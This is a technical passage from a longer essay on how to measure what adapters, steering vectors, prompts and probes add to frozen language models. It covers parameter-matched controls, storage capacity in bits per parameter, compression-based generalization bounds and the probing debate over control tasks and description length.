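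Their flower experiments also show why a control needs enough training time. Increasing training from 100 to 300 passes through the data raised the adapters' accuracy by about 40 points in the runs they label as pretrained, but raised the accuracy of full fine-tuning by 12. An evaluator who stopped both after 100 passes would have badly underestimated how much the adapters could learn.

The language-modelling experiment uses the models most like those that evaluators care about. Hazan and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes on Wikipedia text. The largest had about 1.2 billion parameters, and it needed 1.1 bits more per token with rank-8 adapters on random weights than with full training. They note that it still predicted text better than a tiny fully trained transformer, although the adapters have only 3.6 million parameters. They conclude that each trained parameter improves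 performance more in a large random network.

Their count leaves out the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the vocabulary, which they trained in both models. With the embeddings included, the large model had about 57 million trained parameters and the tiny one had 2.4 million. In a fairer comparison from their own results, a fully trained transformer with 30 million parameters instead predicted the text better than the large random network, even though it had about half as many trained parameters.

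### Equal counts, unequal adapters

Two adapters with the same number of parameters can also differ in how well they work. In LoRA, the matrix A reduces a layer's input to r numbers, and the matrix B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) froze one of the two matrices and trained the other. They chose the learning rate separately for each version because the best rate differs.

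One test used Qwen2.5-1.5B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It adapted only square matrices, so A and B had the same number of parameters. Training B gave an accuracy 7.93 points higher than training A.

Across the whole model, training B outperformed training A with fewer parameters. Training B at rank 1 used 645,120 parameters and reached 53.5%, while training A at rank 2 used 1,017,856 and reached 44.7%. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth noticed this comparison after seeing the results and did not formally test it. The untrained model scored 42.2%, so training A's million parameters added about 2.5 points. But the same untrained model scored 76.6% when the prompt listed the options by letter and the scoring depended on the letter, so training A's low score is very weak evidence about what the model knew.

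The advantage of training B is clearest at ranks 1 to 8 with short training. On OpenBookQA, it disappeared by the end of a run four times as long, mostly because the model with a trained B got worse. The cause of the advantage is still unknown.

Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth recommend reporting the exact number of trainable parameters and comparing each variant with an ordinary LoRA adapter of about the same size. Rank alone is not enough, because A and B can differ in size at the same rank. At rank 2 on this model, B has 1,290,240 parameters in total and A has 1,017,856, since some layers have much larger outputs than inputs. Their practice of choosing the learning rate separately also makes sense for a random or filtered control, because a rate that suits the pretrained model may train the control badly. The control's failure would then look like evidence of latent ability in the pretrained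 model.

*HyperAdapt* (Gurung and Campbell, 2026) multiplies each row and each column of a weight matrix by a trained number. A matrix with n rows and m columns needs n + m parameters, the same number as rank-1 LoRA. But rescaling can only strengthen or weaken what is already in the matrix, so it would leave a matrix of zeros unchanged, whereas LoRA can add a pattern that wasn't there. LoRA could therefore gain more than HyperAdapt on an empty control, even with the same number of parameters.

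### Budgets across kinds of intervention

The mismatch is larger among a prompt, a steering vector and an adapter. The next table gives their nominal sizes for a 7-billion-parameter model of width 3,584, such as Qwen2.5-7B, counting 16 bits for each trained number. A prompt has no trained numbers, so its size is the number of bits needed to pick each token from a vocabulary of about 152,000, or 17.2 bits per token. For LoRA, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) report 81 million parameters at rank 32 on Qwen2.5-7B, and the rank-1 figure is that number divided by 32.

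| Intervention | Trainable parameters | Nominal size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 50 tokens | 0 | 860 |
| One steering vector | 3,584 | 57,344 |
| 20 trained input vectors | 71,680 | 1.1 million |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 2.5 million | 40 million |
| Full fine-tuning | over 7 billion | over 110 billion |

Every prompt has a parameter count of zero, even one that contains a French–English dictionary. But the 5,000-word dictionary from the earlier example supplies more than 61,000 bits, which exceeds the nominal size of a steering vector.

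Interventions with the same parameter count work differently. In a model of width 3,584, 20 trained input vectors have 71,680 parameters in total, as do 20 steering vectors (one in each of 20 layers) and rank-1 LoRA adapters on ten square matrices of that width. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the question is, so it can push the model towards a style of answer but has no direct way to add different facts for different questions. A LoRA adapter's contribution depends on the layer's input, so it can act strongly on some questions and hardly at all on others. Trained input vectors affect the answer only through the frozen model's attention to them, so their effect depends heavily on how that model processes its input.

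Matching nominal bits instead of parameters would not fix this, because an intervention may use little of its nominal size. The steering vector that Sinii and colleagues trained takes up about 57,000 bits, but choosing a single token, which takes 17 bits, reproduced most of its effect. Similarly, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that a trained LoRA update often has a much lower stable rank (a measure of how many directions it effectively uses) than the rank the developer chose.

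Matched parameter counts are therefore most informative when the same matrices are trained in the same layers and only the frozen weights differ. Even then, the same adapter may be able to store more bits on one set of frozen weights than on another.

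## How many bits a trainable parameter can store

How much information a parameter can hold depends first on its precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store it. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so it can't carry more than 16 bits of information, and a 32-bit number can't carry more than 32. A mathematical real number has no such limit, because it can have infinitely many digits.

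Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, used this fact to fit any dataset with a single parameter. Suppose the data are two values of three binary digits each, 110 and 001. Written side by side after the point, they make one number, α = 0.110001, and its first three digits are the first value. Doubling a binary fraction moves every digit one place to the left. After three doublings, dropping anything that lands in front of the point, α has become 0.001, which is the second value. Boué turned this procedure into a smooth formula:

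f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is a value's position in the list, τ is the number of binary digits kept for each value, and α is the only parameter. With the right α, the formula reproduces a drawing of an animal, a recording of the words "Hello world" or a small colour photograph.

For 1,000 values at 8 bits each, α needs about 8,000 bits of precision, or 2,400 decimal digits. The data take up as much space as before but are now stored in the digits of one number. The formula can't predict any value that isn't already encoded in α. A parameter count of one therefore doesn't limit how much information was supplied unless the precision is also reported.

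In practice, adapter parameters are 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so each can store at most 16 or 32 bits. Training may use far fewer, and measuring how many requires an experiment.

### Measuring storage with random tokens

A model that encodes its training text in few bits may have memorized the text, or it may have learned enough English to predict it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) ruled out the second explanation by training on random tokens. They drew each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and a 64-token sequence carries 704. A model with no information about a particular sequence needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If a trained model needs only 204, it must have memorized 500 bits of information about the sequence.

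They trained GPT-style models from scratch, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random datasets of increasing size. Every model with enough capacity memorized the small datasets completely. Beyond a certain dataset size, the total number of memorized bits stopped growing. This plateau, about 3.6 bits per parameter, is the model's storage capacity. A model with a million parameters could therefore memorize about 5,100 of the 704-bit sequences.

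Doubling the precision from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The last digits of an ordinary weight probably have almost no effect on the model's output, whereas every digit of α matters in Boué's formula.

These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. They also depend on the task and the network's design. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and a different family of transformers, and estimated a capacity of only 0.78 bits per parameter.

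### Storage in adapters

An adapter's parameters affect the output only through frozen layers, which might limit how much those parameters can store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on the same kind of 704-bit sequences. Their main frozen model had 2.2 million parameters, which they had pretrained on Wikipedia text.

For each training sequence, they counted the memorized bits as

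memorized bits = max(0, 704 − codelength)

and added these up over the dataset. The pretrained model expected English, so before any adaptation it needed 1,165 bits on average for a random sequence. An adapter had to remove the excess of 461 bits before the measure registered any storage. Tan and colleagues also scored 1,024 random sequences that the adapters had never seen. The result stayed below 0.25 bits per sequence, so the stored bits really were specific to the training data.

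As with whole models, storage levelled off as the dataset grew. A rank-16 LoRA adapter trained for 128,000 steps stored 620,000 bits from a dataset containing 1.4 million bits, and 653,000 from one containing 5.8 million. The table shows the results after 256,000 steps. The last column is the number of parameters times the bits stored per parameter.

| What was trained | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
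|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8.8 million |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |
| 190 trained input vectors | 36,480 | 0.19 | 7,000 |

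Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found for 32-bit training from scratch. The LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Capacity per parameter rose with rank, so the rank-16 adapter stored about 23 times as much in total as the rank-1 adapter, though it had only 16 times as many parameters.

Among four interventions with about 37,000 parameters each, the one that stored the most information held 17 times as much as the one that stored the least. A transformer's MLP layers process each position in the text separately, while its attention layers combine information from different positions. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter stores more than an attention adapter because it changes the internal vector at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions and the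 weights in those averages. Soft prompts, the trained input vectors that Lester and colleagues introduced, stored only enough information to fill about ten sequences. That result comes from a single run with one dataset.

The difference between layers was larger in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained language model. An adapter with about 410,000 parameters stored 2.27 bits per parameter when placed on the MLP layers and 0.53 when placed on the attention layers. At a higher learning rate, the attention adapter stored nothing measurable, so better training settings might narrow the gap.

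None of these measurements is final. On the small model, adapters stored 14–34% less after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, and their storage was still growing by 2–7% with each doubling of training time. The ranking of the adapters did not change, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute numbers. After 16,000 steps, rank-1 adapters stored 2.22 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.00 on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Extending the 0.5B run to 64,000 steps raised its figure to 2.53. Tan and colleagues did not test larger models or measure steering vectors.

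The measure can also miss storage altogether, because it doesn't count sequences that an adapter has only partly learned, even if there are many of them. For three Pythia models, it was zero on the largest datasets because no training sequence fell below 704 bits.

### A random frozen model

Tan and colleagues also put the same rank-16 adapter on three frozen models of the same design. The first was the model pretrained on Wikipedia, the second was one they had pretrained on artificial sequences with simple statistical patterns, and the third had random weights. After 64,000 steps, the adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the first, 2.13 on the second and 0.71 on the third. These results seem to suggest that an adapter needs the features a model learns in pretraining to store much.

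The obstacle was the random model's frozen output layer. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. In the random model, the output layer kept any one token's logit below about 3.8 while the logits of the other 2,047 tokens stayed near zero. No token could therefore get a probability of more than about 2%, whatever the adapter did. Encoding a token with that probability takes over 5 bits, so the adapter could save at most about half of each token's 11 bits. Pretraining had given the other two models larger output scales.

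Tan and colleagues then added one trainable number that multiplied all the logits. Storage on the random model rose from 0.71 to 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the 2.96 on the Wikipedia model with the same addition. They repeated the comparison with other LoRA adapters, keeping the trainable scale on the random model. Four of the five stored 2–7% more on the random model than on the Wikipedia model, and the attention adapter stored 31% more. Pretraining therefore did not increase the amount of random data the adapters could store. It may even have reduced it slightly, because the adapters first had to undo the model's confident predictions of English. The comparisons involving the random model are single runs.

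Two older results seemed to favour trained networks. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 0.4 bits per trainable parameter for random transformers and 2.9 for fully trained ones. But only the embeddings could store the information in the random transformers, so the two kinds of network also differed in where their trainable parameters were. *Memorization for Good* (2023) restricted training to a random subspace of GPT-2's weights. With 1,000 trainable parameters, the pretrained model memorized random data perfectly, but a randomly initialized one could not memorize it efficiently. A poor output scale might explain that failure too, though the experiment did not test this.

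### Consequences for matched controls

These results matter when an evaluator trains the same adapter on a pretrained model and on a control with random weights. If the output scale is frozen, the control's adapter might store only a quarter as much information, and the evaluator could mistake the effect of the frozen scale for a benefit of pretraining. Making the scale trainable adds one parameter to each model and removes most of the problem. Hazan and colleagues trained the output layer of their random networks, which should have the same effect.

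The handicap matters most for results measured in bits. A control that never gives any answer more than 2% probability has long codelengths, but it can still score well on accuracy if the evaluator takes its most probable answer. An evaluator can check for the handicap by training both models on random tokens before the real comparison. If they store about the same amount, a difference on the real task is unlikely to come from storage capacity. It could still come from the control's inability to process English, which memorizing random tokens doesn't require.

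Comparisons between different kinds of intervention are harder to correct. Comparing a set of trained input vectors with a LoRA adapter that has the same number of parameters is unfair if one can store 16 times as much as the other. Matching them on measured capacity would be fairer than matching parameters or nominal bits. For example, 20 input vectors for a model of width 3,584 take up 1.1 million bits, but at 0.19 bits per parameter they would hold about 14,000. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from a tiny model to one thousands of times larger.

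Going by file size, the 207 parameters that RoBERTa-Large needed for the paraphrase task could hold every training label, but at the measured capacity of 3.4 bits each, they would hold only about 700 bits, or less than a fifth of the labels. However, those parameters moved the model through a random subspace, a kind of training that Tan and colleagues did not measure. A real task may also use only a small part of an adapter's capacity, with supervised fine-tuning typically using more of it than reinforcement learning. Because the measurements are lower bounds on capacity, a guaranteed limit on how much an update holds has to start from its file size.

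### How far a small update can overfit

Suppose an update to a frozen model fits in b bits, and training has raised the model's training accuracy, which is the share of the n training problems it solves. The evaluator wants to know how much of this accuracy would carry over to new problems from the same source. Call the share of new problems that the model would solve its true accuracy. A standard three-step argument limits the gap between training accuracy and true accuracy.

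1. Imagine choosing one update before seeing any of the training problems. The training problems then act like a random poll. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of training accuracy exceeding true accuracy by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). With 7,500 problems, the chance of a 2-point excess is at most 0.25%.
2. Real training chooses the update after seeing the problems, and may pick one that does well on them by luck. But b bits can describe at most 2^b different updates. The chance that even one of them exceeds its true accuracy by ε is at most 2^b · e^(−2nε²).
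3. Set this chance equal to a small number d and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − d, training accuracy therefore exceeds true accuracy by no more than

√( (b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n )

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports training either 13 or 120 numbers of 16 bits each on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, so n = 7,500 and b is 208 or 1,920. For b = 208 and d = 0.05, the numerator is 144.2 + 3.0 = 147.2. Dividing by 15,000 gives 0.0098, and the square root is 0.099, so the gap can be about 10 percentage points. For b = 1,920, it can be about 30 points. The next table applies the formula to other interventions on a 7-billion-parameter model, with the same n and d.

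| Update | Size in bits | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One token added to the prompt | 17 | 3 |
| 13 trained numbers | 208 | 10 |
| 120 trained numbers | 1,920 | 30 |
| One steering vector | 57,344 | 163 |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 40 million | 4,300 |

Accuracy can't be off by more than 100 points, so the bounds in the last two rows are uninformative. With 7,500 problems, the bound reaches 100 points at about 21,600 bits, or 1,350 numbers of 16 bits. Even if a rank-1 LoRA adapter could be compressed to 2 bits per parameter, it would still be more than 200 times that size.

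An adapter can have an empty bound on its error rate without having memorized its training data. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted models that classify chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. In one test with 792 labelled examples, a standard LoRA adapter made errors on 11.2% of new cases, but the bound on its error rate was 100%, which rules nothing out. A tiny adapter made errors on 14.3%, but its bound was 38.2%. It consisted of 32 numbers at 2 bits each and one shared 16-bit scale, or 80 bits before small overheads. Standard LoRA gave an empty bound in every case they tried, including one with about 300,000 examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), which gave the first useful bounds of this kind for language models, had already found that LoRA alone was too large to give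 a useful bound on next-token prediction error.

### What the bound assumes

The evaluator must fix the coding scheme before anyone looks at the training problems, because a scheme chosen afterwards could itself contain the answers. The scheme specifies how to turn b bits into an updated model, including which weights to change, how to round the numbers and which random matrices to use. Lamb and colleagues therefore count everything the receiver needs that depends on the training data, including the rounding scale and the random seed. Choosing the best of K settings after seeing the results adds log₂ K bits, so choosing among a thousand adds only about 10. A prompt written in advance adds no bits, but the evaluator must count the bits used to select a prompt for its score on the training problems.

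The training needed to find an update doesn't count toward its size in bits. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) took advantage of this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a large LoRA adapter on a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained a second update with 3,984 parameters to imitate the adapted model. They rounded each parameter to one of five values and compressed the list. The final updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits and kept 84–97% of the larger adapter's accuracy.

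Zhu and colleagues had between 439,000 and 2.5 million training problems per subject, so they could guarantee that the true accuracy was within 6–11 points of the measured one. With only GSM8K's 7,500 problems, the guaranteed gap for the same updates would have been about 40 to 61 points. Their version of the bound also covers models that sample their answers at random, and it gives more probable updates shorter codes, whereas the formula above treats all 2^b updates alike. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) states this general form, in which the logarithm of one over the update's prior probability replaces b ln 2.

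The frozen model must also be independent of the particular training problems. It may already encode a lot of information about the subject, and Lamb and colleagues point out that this is why a short update can be enough. But if pretraining included the training problems and their answers, the frozen model could score well on them with an update of zero bits, and the bound would not apply. This is a practical concern for GSM8K, because Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data of the Qwen models they trained may have included similar examples.

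Finally, the guarantee holds only if the training problems are drawn independently from the same source as the new ones, so it does not cover chemistry problems for an update that passes on school mathematics.

### Small updates and latent ability

If a GSM8K answer takes about 10 bits, a 208-bit update can store only about 20 of the 7,500 training answers. Raising training accuracy from 76% to 91% means solving 1,125 more problems, so memorized answers can't account for a gain that large. The update must have changed something that helps with many problems.

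The update could still have taught the model something new. The bound depends on the size of the update and the number of problems, not on what the frozen model knew. Li and colleagues got a random network to balance a pole by training four parameters, which take up only 128 bits at 32 bits each.

A short update can also supply a missing fact on which a whole task depends. Suppose a model can carry out a standard cipher but can't read a company's messages because it has never seen the company's 128-bit key. An update containing the key would let it read all of them, including new ones. With 7,500 training messages, the bound would limit the gap to at most 8 points. The update would supply a key that no ordinary prompt could have elicited from the model, without storing any of the messages.

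## Description length and the dispute over probes

In 2019 and 2020, language model researchers argued over a simpler version of this problem. Their intervention was a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations. If a probe learns to tell nouns from verbs, the activations may already encode the difference, or the probe may have learned it from its training labels.

Much of the argument concerned ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 gives each word a vector that ignores context, and layers 1 and 2 adjust that vector to fit the sentence. The usual task was to label every word in newspaper text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using about 950,000 labelled words for training. Most words nearly always have the same tag, but for some the tag depends on context. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music".

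### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe could learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "pizza" might always be a verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags from ordinary text. A probe that predicts them must have memorized each word's tag, which also works on the test set because most test words appear in the training set. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

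| Probe on ELMo's layer 1 | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not help, but reducing the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

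Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, so the probe may rely more on word identity there. On an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on layer 2, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

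High accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the frozen model when the probe can memorize almost anything. But selectivity doesn't divide the 97.2% into a part from the model and a part from the probe, since a probe that can memorize random tags may not have needed to memorize the real ones. In a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the control than on the real task. Its accuracy on the real task was still higher than a simpler probe's, at 92.3% against 89.0%.

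Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. A good control has to preserve whatever shortcut the experimenter wants to rule out. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Real probes outscored these controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

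### The data-processing objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the choice between a knowledgeable model and a probe that learned the task is a false one. They defined the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tags T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to send a tag T without using the activations R, and H(T | R) is the average number needed when the best possible predictor uses them.

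They object that the activations can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does, because the model computes the activations from the sentence. This is the data-processing inequality. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, the activations can't contain less information either, because someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. The two amounts are then equal, so probing can only measure a fact about language.

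A probe's average codelength cannot be lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest codelength gives the closest estimate of it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also point out that a simple lookup table would do as well as possible on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Maximizing selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

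Their own control keeps the real tags but removes the context from the input. They applied it to multilingual BERT in eleven languages, comparing its activations with fastText word vectors, which ignore context. An English tag takes 3.61 bits to send with no input, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's advantage over fastText is only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the 3.61 bits. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's advantage in English was 12%, the largest in any of the languages.

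In six of the eleven languages, BERT gave no advantage over fastText in predicting tags, and in Basque it did worse by 0.06 bits. A perfect probe could not do worse with BERT, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Real probes learn from limited data, which for Basque was about 73,000 words. The definition leaves out how hard the information is for a probe to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction".

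Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction by writing a probe's average codelength as

H(T) − I(T; R) + D

where D is the number of extra bits the probe needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. A short codelength can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, which makes D small. They also argued that randomizing the tags and randomizing the activations should favour the same probes. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, though, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high because switching between accuracy and codelength within either criterion gave similarly low correlations. A more natural reading is that the choice between accuracy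 and codelength matters a great deal.

### Two codes for a model and its data

The minimum-description-length principle says to prefer the explanation that lets someone send the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to send the explanation. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) traces it to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. Its most direct form is the *two-part code*, in which the sender describes the model and then uses it to encode the labels:

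total = L(model) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the description of the model has a fixed length, while the description of the labels grows with their number. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits to encode per label, while a complicated rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The complicated rule gives a shorter total only when there are more than 3,000 labels. Marty and colleagues report that neural networks shift from simple features to complex ones as data increases, as this trade-off predicts.

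The two-part code works badly for neural networks if the sender writes out the weights. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training labels, which take only 166,000 bits to send without a model.

The *prequential code*, which Alice and Bob used earlier, sends no weights. It comes from the statistician Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), and its name combines "predictive" and "sequential". In the following example, the labels are yes-or-no answers, and each label's probability comes from the model trained on the labels before it.

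| Label | Probability of the correct answer | Cost in bits | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 2.55 |

A model that learned nothing would give every label a probability of 0.5 and need 5 bits. A model that learned more cautiously than the one in the table, giving the last three labels a probability of 0.6 each, would need 4.21 bits. It would predict the same answers, so the two would have the same accuracy.

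Speed of learning makes a bigger difference over a long sequence. Suppose two models end up equally accurate, each needing 0.1 bits per label. One needs 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels, and the other needs 1 bit for each of the first 5,000. For 10,000 labels, the fast learner's total is 1,090 bits and the slow learner's is 5,500. Either final model would need 1,000 bits for the whole set, so learning added 90 bits for the fast learner and 4,500 for the slow one. Excess description length is calculated with a similar subtraction, but the final model is tested on new labels.

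*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several codes for the labels of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the set of handwritten digits. The table gives the results in thousands of bits.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| All weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9.3 | over 92.8 |
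| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The random-subspace row uses the intrinsic dimensions that Li and colleagues measured. Their LeNet needed 290 parameters on MNIST, or 9,280 bits at 32 bits each. The trained model reaches only 90% accuracy, and the total doesn't include the bits needed to send the labels with it. The prequential code sends every label in less than half that total, using a network that reaches 99.5% accuracy.

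The variational code is a two-part code that describes each weight only as precisely as the labels require. Although training directly minimizes its length, the code was about five times as long as the prequential code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier could not fully explain the gap. It may arise because the simple probability distributions used to describe the weights fit the best solutions poorly.

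The prequential code has its own weakness, because a large network may overfit the first few labels and make confident mistakes on the next ones. After 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, one network needed fewer bits per label than encoding without a model, but its running total stayed above the no-model total until about 5,000 labels. Switching between models as the data grows reduces this problem.

Neither code rewards memorization of completely random labels. There are far fewer short messages than possible sets of labels, so for any code, the chance of saving more than 11 bits on such a set is at most 1 in 1,024. A network can reach 100% training accuracy on shuffled labels, but a prequential code has to send each label before the network can memorize it. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are different because a word has the same tag every time it appears. A code can use that pattern to save bits,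 but only after learning each word's tag separately.

### Codelength in place of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment and measured codelength as well as accuracy. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They computed codelength prequentially, retraining the probe as the labelled data grew from 0.1% of the training set to all of it. Without a model, encoding the labels would take more than 5 million bits.

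| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A word always has the same layer-0 vector and the same random tag, so a large enough probe can match them perfectly, whereas some real tags depend on context that layer 0 lacks. But the probe can't learn a word's random tag until it has seen that word, and the codelength includes the extra bits needed to encode tags it can't yet predict. Across ten probe settings on layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

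The variational code gave similar results, with 163,000 bits for the real tags on layer 0 and 267,000 for the random ones. The training method also removed units the probe didn't need, leaving 33 to 75 in the first hidden layer for the real tags and 214 to 308 for the random ones. Voita and Titov suggest that Blier and Ollivier got poor results from variational codes because of the particular method they used.

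Codelength also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random numbers. On layer 1, this reduced tagging accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but it raised the codelength from 192,000 bits to 294,000. In a task where the probe judges whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the random network gave slightly higher accuracy than the word vectors alone (90.7% against 89.9%) but a longer prequential code (65,000 bits against 60,000).

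Codelength therefore captures a difference in effort that accuracy misses, without a search for a probe of the right size. But it doesn't set a number of bits above which the probe must have learned the property by itself. The 96,000 bits for layer 1 in the first experiment are hard to interpret without the 515,000 for random tags, as are the 192,000 in the second without the 294,000 for the random network. Codelength also depends on the training method, the number of labels and, to a lesser extent, the kind of probe.

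### Usable information

The data-processing objection assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, published a definition without that assumption shortly before Pimentel and colleagues' paper. They first choose a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X provides about Y is then

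I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average codelength that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X.

The main example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, an eavesdropper could recover the text, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted version contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original. An ordinary reader can use only the original. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it can't create mutual information. Similarly, a layer of a language model can contain more usable information about grammar than the raw sentence.

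If V contains every possible function, usable information becomes mutual information and Pimentel and colleagues' result applies again. The definition gives one precise meaning to "ease of extraction", but it doesn't determine which V to choose, and the choice can change the conclusion. Xu and colleagues tested features trained to hide an attribute, such as race or gender, from one kind of neural network, and found on three datasets that other kinds of network could still extract it. A probe's failure likewise shows only that probes of its kind could not find the property.

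In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this definition to measure what a layer adds to the word vectors. They trained one linear probe on the word vectors alone and another on the word vectors and the layer together, then compared their codelengths. The usual method trains a probe on each separately, which penalizes a layer for losing information that the word vectors already provide. By that method, ELMo's layer 1 improved on the word vectors by 0.20 bits per tag and layer 2 by 0.16. With the word vectors and the layer together, the improvements were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the difference between the layers.

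Usable information and description length measure different things. Usable information depends on the best predictor in V, however many labels it takes to find. A large lookup table counts as usable if V contains it, even if learning it takes 900,000 labels. The length of the prequential code also reflects how many labels it takes to find the predictor, but the experimenter still has to choose a family of probes, as Hewitt and colleagues point out.

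### From probes to adapters

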